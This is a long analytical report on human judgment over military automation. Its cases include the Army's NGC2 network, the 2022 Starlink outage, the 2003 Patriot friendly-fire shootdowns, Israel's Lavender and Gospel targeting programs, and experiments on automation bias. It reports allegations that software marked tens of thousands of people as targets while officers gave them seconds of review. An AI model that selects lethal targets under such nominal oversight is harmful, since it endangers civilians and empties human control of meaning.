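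Spectrum Strike was still a competition in the summer of 2026, and live demonstrations were tentatively scheduled for 25 August at Fort Carson, Colorado. DIU says it intends to buy successful software if funds are available, and a trial with an Army unit also depends on funding. On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on speeding up the use of counter-drone systems, some of which work by jamming. ExecutiveGov reports that the memo directs the department's chief information officer to support Spectrum Strike. According to a department release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the software should incorporate the spectrum requirements of counter-drone systems.

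The memo puts pressure on the people who remain in the process. Each approval step must have an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation, and officials who deny a request to use a counter-drone system must explain why. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth, in a corrected version dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". An official who must justify every refusal has a reason to approve doubtful requests. However, according to the department's release, the memo does not change the rules on operational use of counter-drone systems.

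Another DIU project leaves the human's role open. DIU wants software that combines sensor data on missile and space threats and displays results within five seconds, preferably two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) quotes the requirement that alerts support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". The same product could inform an analyst or trigger another machine, depending on how its users configure it.

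### The Army's memo on its new command network

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is much closer to everyday use. It gives US Army units shared data, applications and communications in place of separate systems for artillery, logistics and other functions. It is broader than a network controller, and the Army's public descriptions don't establish that AI chooses the routes its data takes. But it carries the information a strike depends on. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praised it in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) for helping the force find a target, process the data and attack faster than an enemy.

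In a memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a technology official in the office of the Army's chief information officer, warned of an early prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report, says that any authorised user could open every application and all data, regardless of security clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of users' actions.

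The prototype also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without being detected and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk". He also saw a rush to add capabilities "without actual oversight or process to do it" (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

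Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, responded that the memo was part of a process for sorting and mitigating vulnerabilities. Anduril, which leads the companies building the prototype, called the findings an "outdated snapshot", and its partner Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform. Garciga said the Army had fixed most problems within days or weeks but one application still needed work, according to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

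The Army has plausibly fixed many of the faults, since early prototypes often have serious ones and security reviews exist to find them. Army officials later described further precautions in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026): security teams continuously scan new software, every application goes through a technical review before use, and Army Cyber Command has tested the system's defences. These measures mostly concern protecting the software from attack and don't establish whether the Army can now reconstruct what a particular officer saw before approving a strike.

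In the depot example, if the strike killed the passengers on the bus, investigators would want to know whether the officer ignored the wide view or never received it. A log of the officer's actions might show which feeds the officer opened but not which ones the network had dropped. Investigators would also need the controller's own log, including the values it used and the state of the link at the time.

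The Army has moved quickly since the memo. Soldiers in the 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions used the prototype in a series of exercises, and in July 2026 the Army declared it ready for wider use. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized". By September, III Armored Corps was receiving a basic version (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that in October the Army was also delivering the software to I Corps, which commands forces in the Indo-Pacific. It values Anduril's latest contract at up to $1.8 billion.

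The Army plans to field NGC2 across the whole force but has not yet done so. Defense Daily's *NGC2 Architecture To Be Deployed Across Army’s I Corps* reports that Anduril expects the system to reach all of I Corps by the end of 2027, but told reporters that there is no fixed plan for later units. Limits on funding could also slow fielding. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a December 2025 draft of the annual defence act would withhold half of the programme's funds until Congress had enough proof that the system worked.

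### The Starlink interruption of 2022

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing in the Kherson region when many of them lost Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Three people familiar with the events told Reuters that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to an investigation republished by Insurance Journal (2025). Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals.

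Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and long-range artillery units that used Starlink for aiming struggled to hit targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces told Reuters that, as a result, troops failed to surround a Russian position in the town of Beryslav. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the interruption does not seem to have decided the campaign.

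SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. Musk had written a few months earlier that the company "would never do such a thing". The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence for the order. Two named Ukrainians who were in the area said they lost service, one for several hours and the other for several days. The account of Musk's order comes from unnamed sources, who believed he feared Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. Reuters treats the episode as separate from the better-known dispute over Crimea, where Musk said he had refused a request to provide coverage, not switched it off.

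The case is evidence that a person who controls a connection can alter a military operation without touching a weapon. It is not evidence about how AI behaves, because no AI made the decision. It also shows a weakness in asking only whether a human decided. If the sources are right, a human decided deliberately, but the Ukrainian commanders whose operation depended on the decision had no part in it.

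The troops also couldn't tell whether a technical fault, sabotage or a deliberate order had caused the failure, and Ukrainian officials who called the Pentagon got few explanations. Such failures can be unintentional. In July 2025, an internal software problem interrupted Starlink worldwide for several hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it was down across the entire front. If a controller reduced only one unit's connection instead of cutting everyone's, that unit might have even less chance of learning the cause.

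### Ordinary engineering or part of the decision to use force?

One view is that network control is ordinary engineering and needs no weapons-style rule. Directive 3000.09 fits this view because it excludes systems that aren't weapons. Networks have always had to prioritize some traffic. People who configure them by hand also drop useful feeds, and they adapt more slowly than AI does when an enemy jams a link. If every change had to wait for approval, the headquarters might lose all four feeds instead of one, and the officer would know even less about the depot.

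A rule for every link that carries strike data would also be very broad. NGC2 is meant to serve artillery, intelligence, supply and other functions over a shared network, so the same satellite link might carry both target coordinates and food orders. The rule would require specialists to apply weapons procedures to much of the Army's communications equipment, probably with little benefit to civilians near a depot.

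These arguments are strong against requiring a person to approve each routing decision but weaker against having any rule on human judgment, because the directive doesn't require approval of each action even for weapons. Someone could exercise judgment over a controller in advance, as with an autonomous weapon, by deciding which information it must protect when capacity runs short.

The case for a specific rule is strongest where the software ranks information by its importance to the mission, as the kind of controller DARPA wants would do. A simple router might put voice calls ahead of file transfers without distinguishing a close video from a wide view. If a controller ranks those two views, the ranking implies a judgment about how much it matters to see civilians before a strike. That is a judgment about the use of force, even if it was written into a configuration file by someone thinking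 about bandwidth.

The simple router can also drop the wide view, with the same result for the people on the bus. The officer approving a strike therefore needs to know when information is missing, whatever the cause. Oversight should always cover whether the officer knows what is missing. If the controller ranks information by its use in the mission, oversight should also cover the values it uses. Neither requires anyone to approve 7,200 route changes an hour.

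Some software for managing the radio spectrum also acts against the enemy. In 2026 the US companies L3Harris and Shield AI tested a system in which drones detect and neutralise threats in the spectrum without human involvement, according to the companies as reported in РБК-Україна's *Дрони почали ухвалювати рішення без людини*. Such a system could fall under the directive if it jams an enemy transmitter, but it would probably not need the directive's senior review.

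A controller that only moves friendly traffic away from the jammed frequency would still fall outside the directive, even though it could have more influence on whether a strike goes ahead. On balance, human-judgment rules should cover a controller when it selects the information someone will rely on to approve an attack. Ordinary engineering standards are enough for most of its other work. The same reasoning applies whether information is missing or wrong. False missile tracks showed the danger of wrong information in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

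## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air defence crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In both cases the crews thought they were firing at a missile. The shootdowns are the best-documented case of people who had the authority to hold fire but lacked the information to know they should. They are not evidence of how today's AI performs, because Patriot's software followed fixed rules and predates modern machine learning.

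### How a Patriot battery identifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a crew watches symbols for the objects the radar is tracking. The software classifies each object by its speed, altitude and path, and by its response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

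*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that Patriot can't fire in semi-automatic mode until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, says its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and classification mistakes are more likely.

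### The Tornado, 22 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings.

Before the engines started, ground crew checked that the aircraft's encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, worked. On the way back, the aircrew checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. Shortly before 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March (still 22 March in London), the pilot began descending towards the base. The descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a symbol on the battery's screen showed one coming straight at the Patriot crew. The battery sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and the missile hit the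 Tornado at about 17,900 feet, instantly killing the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams.

The rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The software had already classified the object as a missile, so in practice the crew was deciding only whether to defend itself.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send Mode 4 signals, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a Tornado whose IFF had lost all power would probably not have answered Mode 1 either.

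The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that the weapon chose its own targets. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

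Patriot crews were also barred from engaging an unknown aircraft in a safe air corridor, even if its IFF had failed, according to a battery commander quoted in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet*. That rule didn't protect the Tornado because the software had classified it as a missile rather than an aircraft.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

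After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk with another F/A-18. A Patriot battery near Karbala, in central Iraq, reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

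According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. There was no Iraqi missile. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the false track, found White's aircraft and destroyed it, killing him.

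In the Washington Post's simpler version, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley wrote fourteen years later, but he had studied the shootdowns for the Army, and his version explains how the launch happened. If he is right, commanders had added a human decision as a safeguard, but the person who made it didn't realise it would fire the weapon.

The time available is less certain than for the Tornado. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US secretary of defense, also investigated, but its full report is classified and the public summary has no timeline. As a rough guide, the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* reports that crews had about 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's shortest-range missiles.

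Unlike the isolated battery in Kuwait, the batteries near Karbala could communicate with their command centre, but the connection spread the mistake. The Washington Post's account does not establish whether White's IFF worked. On Hawley's account, a working IFF might not have helped, because no aircraft was at the false track's position to reply.

### How overlapping radars can create a false missile

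A radar calculates an aircraft's distance from the time its pulse takes to reach the aircraft and return. The calculation fails if the echo comes from another radar's pulse. Postol proposed in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that this could happen when two similar radars in the same operating mode track one aircraft.

Suppose radars A and B are equally far from an aircraft, and A sends its pulse a ten-thousandth of a second after B. B then receives the echo of A's pulse a ten-thousandth of a second after its own. If B processes the later echo as its own, it overestimates the pulse's round trip by 30 kilometres and shows a "ghost" 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft.

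Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expresses the error in the journey as

dL = c dt + dR

where c is the speed of light, dt is the delay between the two pulses, and dR is the difference between the aircraft's distances from the two radars. The ghost's distance is wrong by half of dL. If the delay shrank by ten microseconds every second, the ghost would seem to approach at 1.5 kilometres per second relative to the aircraft. That is far faster than a fighter, so the software could easily classify it as a ballistic missile.

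Sharing tracks between radars can make a false missile more convincing. Suppose each of two radars has a one in a thousand chance of showing a false missile. If the errors are independent, the chance that both show one is one in a million. If the radars interfere with each other and the same interference causes both errors, that chance could be close to one in a thousand, and the second report would add almost no evidence.

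It is uncertain whether this happened near Karbala. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and according to the Arms Control Association, the Army's history of the war lists interference as a possible contributor. Postol's mechanism is one possible form of such interference. The Defense Science Board (2005) cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

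### Automation, data and training

Patriot's automation contributed to both shootdowns, but in different ways. The system misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Engineers had based the criteria for such missiles on the many types available worldwide, and the British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. For the F/A-18, Hawley points to the all-or-nothing automatic mode, which gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

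The Defense Science Board also found that the largely automatic procedures were a poor match for the war. They suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in a thousand as a missile, a crew that believed every missile symbol would have been wrong about 41 times and right nine times.

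The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked data that might have corrected the software, while the command centre near Karbala received false data from two batteries. The Defense Science Board concluded that the links and software needed to combine tracks from different air defence systems were "simply not there". The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal information paper, reports that Patriot units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not share information about anomalies they had seen, so a crew could encounter a fault that another unit already knew about.

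Training made crews less likely to question what they saw. According to the British board, the Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley describes training built around rote drills, and according to the Army's paper, soldiers knew very little about how the settings loaded into Patriot affected the air battle.

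Better training would have helped most with the F/A-18, if it had taught the director that a ready launcher would fire. For the Tornado, a working IFF would have been more reliable than better training. A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but scepticism alone doesn't tell a crew which missile symbol is false, and waiting could be fatal if the missile is real. The British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

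### What the inquiries recommended and what changed

The British board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between the people who plan airspace and those who operate in it. The senior officer who reviewed its work also recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

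The Defense Science Board wanted the US armed forces to repair Mode 4, which had also performed poorly in training exercises, and to improve how air defence systems share information. It recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, and changes to Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control.

The most immediate change came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that to be practical, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one.

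The Army later added oversight to engagement decisions, included similar incidents in training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change may be that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. But in 2017 he wrote that training was still too short, soldiers moved on before becoming proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software.

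The investigators disagreed about individual blame. Central Command found that the crew in the Tornado case had followed the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

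### What carries over to present systems

Hawley says systems like Patriot already had to operate under "positive human control" in 2003, but nobody clearly defined the phrase, and officials considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The rule did not ensure that the operator could recognise a false track or understand what an order would do.

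Officers who rely on decision-support systems and network controllers may also lack time to check what they receive, and reports that share a faulty source may seem to confirm each other. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, therefore recommended that states consider human control over the whole targeting process, including technology that contributes to targeting without making the final decision.

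A better classifier might help. The Center for a New American Security's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) argues that AI could reduce friendly fire and civilian deaths by identifying targets more accurately, and notes that human operators made most of the misidentifications behind civilian casualties in Afghanistan. This is a serious argument against assuming that less automation is always safer. But a classifier can't use an IFF reply it doesn't receive, and it may still make mistakes if its radar data contains a false target.

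The comparison is limited because Patriot had the narrow task of classifying flying objects, and engineers could inspect and tighten its written criteria. A model that searches video and intercepted messages for targets has a much broader task, and the reasons for its outputs may be harder to inspect. The shootdowns therefore can't show how often modern targeting software makes mistakes, or whether it would make more than Patriot did.

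They do suggest looking for such mistakes early in development. *Machine Failing* (2024) links military accidents to development processes that leave operators' feedback until final testing, when it is too late to change the basic design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) likewise argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. In 1992, eleven years before the shootdowns, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on Patriot's automatic mode.

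Time pressure also differs. The Patriot crews had a minute or two to decide and believed that waiting could kill them or the troops they were protecting. An officer considering an attack on a fuel depot can often wait for intelligence from another source, unless there are too many other nominated targets to review in the time available.

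## Lavender in Gaza, and experiments on human approval

An Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds, during the Gaza war, on each person that a program called Lavender had marked as a militant. That is less time than the Patriot crews had, although the person posed no immediate danger to the officer. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account of how they approve targets. Experiments give some idea of how well people catch a machine's mistakes, though they can't establish which account is right.

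### What the officers reported

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’* that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza with little human oversight. The two outlets had already reported in 2023 on the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other objects as targets.

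Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation. The score depended on how many characteristics a person shared with militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. The training data included some civil defence workers, so the program may have learned to treat their habits as signs of militancy. According to the officers in *‘Lavender’*, the list of potential targets grew to as many as 37,000 names, and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

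Ynetnews reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that 90 percent were accurate, and the IDF then approved wide use. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants.

The accuracy figure may not hold if commanders change the threshold, the score above which people are put on the list. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90, and 5 percent of them are not militants. Commanders then lower the threshold to 70, which adds 27,000 people, 20 percent of whom are not militants. The list now has 37,000 names and an error rate of about 16 percent, although nobody has changed the program. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know what threshold the unit was using when it took its sample.

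The army did not require officers to examine why Lavender had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence, according to an extract published by Longreads (2024). One source usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male. This check can catch a woman whom Lavender marked by mistake, but it cannot show whether a man belongs to Hamas. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes an officer who told the Guardian of having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

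Another of the Guardian's sources trusted Lavender more than a grieving soldier, since everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October 2023. That is a reasonable point, because analysts make mistakes without AI too, and a 10 percent error rate doesn't by itself show that Lavender did worse than they would have.

Two of the officers also alleged that early in the war the army allowed attacks that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior militant. Commanders made this rule, and it would have allowed the same number of deaths even if Lavender had never misidentified anyone.

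The Gospel mainly increased the number of targets nominated. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the program produced 100 a day. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that he was comparing how many targets the army generated, not how many it attacked. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by December 2023, and that the military said the Gospel was helping it reduce civilian casualties.

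### The Israeli military's account

The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. The IDF also said it used no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes an approval process involving several people. When the Gospel suggests an object, an intelligence analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, including its sources. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. Other specialists add their assessments, and for each individual strike an operational commander must weigh the military advantage against the expected harm to civilians before deciding whether to proceed. Under these rules, neither program's output can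 be the sole basis for identifying a target.

The Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) obtained a similar answer through a freedom of information request. According to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the army replied in February 2024 that the Gospel gives the analyst the information behind each recommendation, and that at least one other party separately reviews the analyst's decision. ACRI was not satisfied with these assurances and asked the attorney general to set up an independent investigation.

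The IDF last updated its published account in October 2026. It still maintains that neither program selects targets autonomously.

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the IDF's account concerns what its rules require, while the officers mostly describe what they did. Both accounts could be true, because an analyst who glances at a name for 20 seconds and passes it on has still completed the required step. If the next officer does the same, every required person has approved the target. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

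On other points the two sides contradict each other. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Three of these people said Lavender scored how likely someone was to be a militant, the kind of prediction the IDF denied making. Belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number, though people displaced by war also change both.

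According to the same investigation, officers could take anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) cite the Post's reporting in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* and conclude that the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the army's use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

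That conclusion is too strong, because the Post's sources also described very limited checks. Two said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation. Another person said that at times the only thing to confirm was that the target was male. So checks of 20 seconds were probably not the general practice, but they may well have happened in some units, particularly for low-ranking suspects.

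The claims about how much civilian harm was permitted are the best corroborated. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to Country News, and the military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but insisted that it followed the law. Dawn relays the newspaper's finding that mid-ranking officers could order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The IDF denies that it approves civilian harm by category. The military could set a general ceiling and still assess each strike below it, but the higher the ceiling, the fewer strikes those assessments would stop.

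Some of those assessments also came from software. A soldier told the Post about a program that estimated how full about 50 buildings in northern Gaza were. It divided the number of phones connected to a nearby mobile phone mast by the number of people who normally lived in the district, and showed a green light if the result was 25 percent or less. A commander then decided whether to bomb.

Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the mast detects 2,000 phones. The program calculates 20 percent and shows green. If there is only one working phone for every two people, because children have none and many batteries are flat, then 4,000 people are present and the light should not be green. The commander would see a colour and might not know how the program chose it. Human Rights Watch (2024) likewise found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty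 data and inexact approximations.

Senior commanders also did not know whether a recommendation in their daily reports came from an algorithm or from human sources, according to the Post. One former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. Commanders can't be more sceptical of AI recommendations if they don't know which ones came from AI.

### What has emerged since

No outsider has been able to test these claims on the systems themselves. Fortune could not verify the unnamed sources, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged in 2024 that nobody could fully assess the claims without access to the systems. IEMed (2025) reported in May 2025 that the IDF still had not granted access. The 10 percent error rate remains an internal estimate that anonymous officers gave to journalists.

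Most of what has appeared in 2026 is further testimony or analysis of earlier journalism. In a paper published in June, Taylor Kate Woodcock, a legal researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, argued that Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Rehak identifies Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, developers give a program data on known militants and on many people whose status nobody has established, and the program looks for people who resemble the known militants. It can find people with similar habits, but a militant's cousin or grocer may share many of those habits. The interview also covers *Naza*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor in which soldiers describe the army's methods. The film won a special jury prize at the Venice film festival in September.

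According to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, a later +972 investigation alleges that when the army killed someone an algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a "terrorist". TRT Haber is hostile to Israel, and the claim needs better confirmation. If it is true, the army deprived itself of its best means of measuring the error rate, because it would have recorded every mistaken killing as a success.

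Another figure from 2026 shows how easily such numbers mislead. An executive of the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems presented a slide at a London conference about Tzayad, the army's digital command system. *850,000 Marked*, from the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, reports that the slide showed 850,000 "real-time intel targets" by the end of 2025. Elbit later said the number referred to processed operational data, not to enemy targets or strikes. The company also claimed that Tzayad had cut the time needed to coordinate a strike from as much as 50 minutes to as little as one, with a "man in the loop" for the final decision.

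There is much less evidence for claims that Israel has used the same programs in Iran. In March 2026 Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that Israel appeared to be using AI there without human oversight. His example, in Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), was the bombing of a place in Tehran called Police Park, which has nothing to do with the police. A hurried human analyst could also have mistaken it for a police site from its name on a map, so the example does not show that AI chose the target.

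### How people respond to a machine's advice

Experiments avoid the problem of access, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile. They practised on five aircraft with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, which were partly hidden.

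In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The instructions described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers scripted the advice and made about half of it wrong, at random.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to complete beginners distrusting AI, people who know a little overestimating it, and people who know a lot judging it more accurately.

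These percentages measure how often people changed their answers, whether they were correcting a mistake or abandoning a right answer. The participants were also poor at the task, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. A person who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

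### The same test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had some university education. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

After wrong AI advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes toward it. Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

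People can also wrongly reject good advice from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

In the experiment, Kahn and colleagues counted algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, far more than the share in which participants accepted bad advice. But this count seems to include people who had no reason to switch. The paper has 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 or so expected if every easier round with AI advice counted (236 cadets, five rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions). If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got matching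 advice and kept the answer would count as averse to the algorithm. The figures therefore don't establish how much good advice the cadets rejected, or that rejecting good advice was more common than accepting bad advice.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and about equally often for AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but in this experiment the testing label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If a command tells its officers that a program is 90 percent accurate, that might influence even well-trained officers, whether or not the figure is still true.

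The experiment was easier than reviewing Lavender's nominations in two ways. The cadets answered before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing Lavender's list started with a name the program had already marked. The cadets also had a picture to check, while an officer who sees only a name and a score has nothing to compare the score with. But real officers know their work and have far more reason to be careful than students who earned a few bonus points for taking part.

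Neither experiment used a working AI system. A current model could generate a fluent justification for a wrong identification, and the scripted advice in these experiments can't show how officers would react to one. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, in which a person overlooks something because the machine gave no alert.

### Training and interface changes

All West Point cadets learn to work with AI and receive military instruction. Kahn and colleagues think this training likely explains the cadets' results but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. They took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common, and all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. Adjusting for practice scores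 and background helps, but only an experiment that trained some people and not others could isolate the effect of training.

Horowitz and Kahn found a related pattern among people with little confidence in their ability to identify aircraft. Those with more background in AI made better use of an algorithm's suggested corrections, and accuracy rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This again compares different people and does not test a training course.

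For interfaces, Kahn and colleagues point to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which favours designs that make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Explaining why Lavender marked someone would therefore not necessarily improve the analyst's review. Asking the analyst to find a separate source before seeing the score might work better, since the analyst would then form a view first, as the cadets did.

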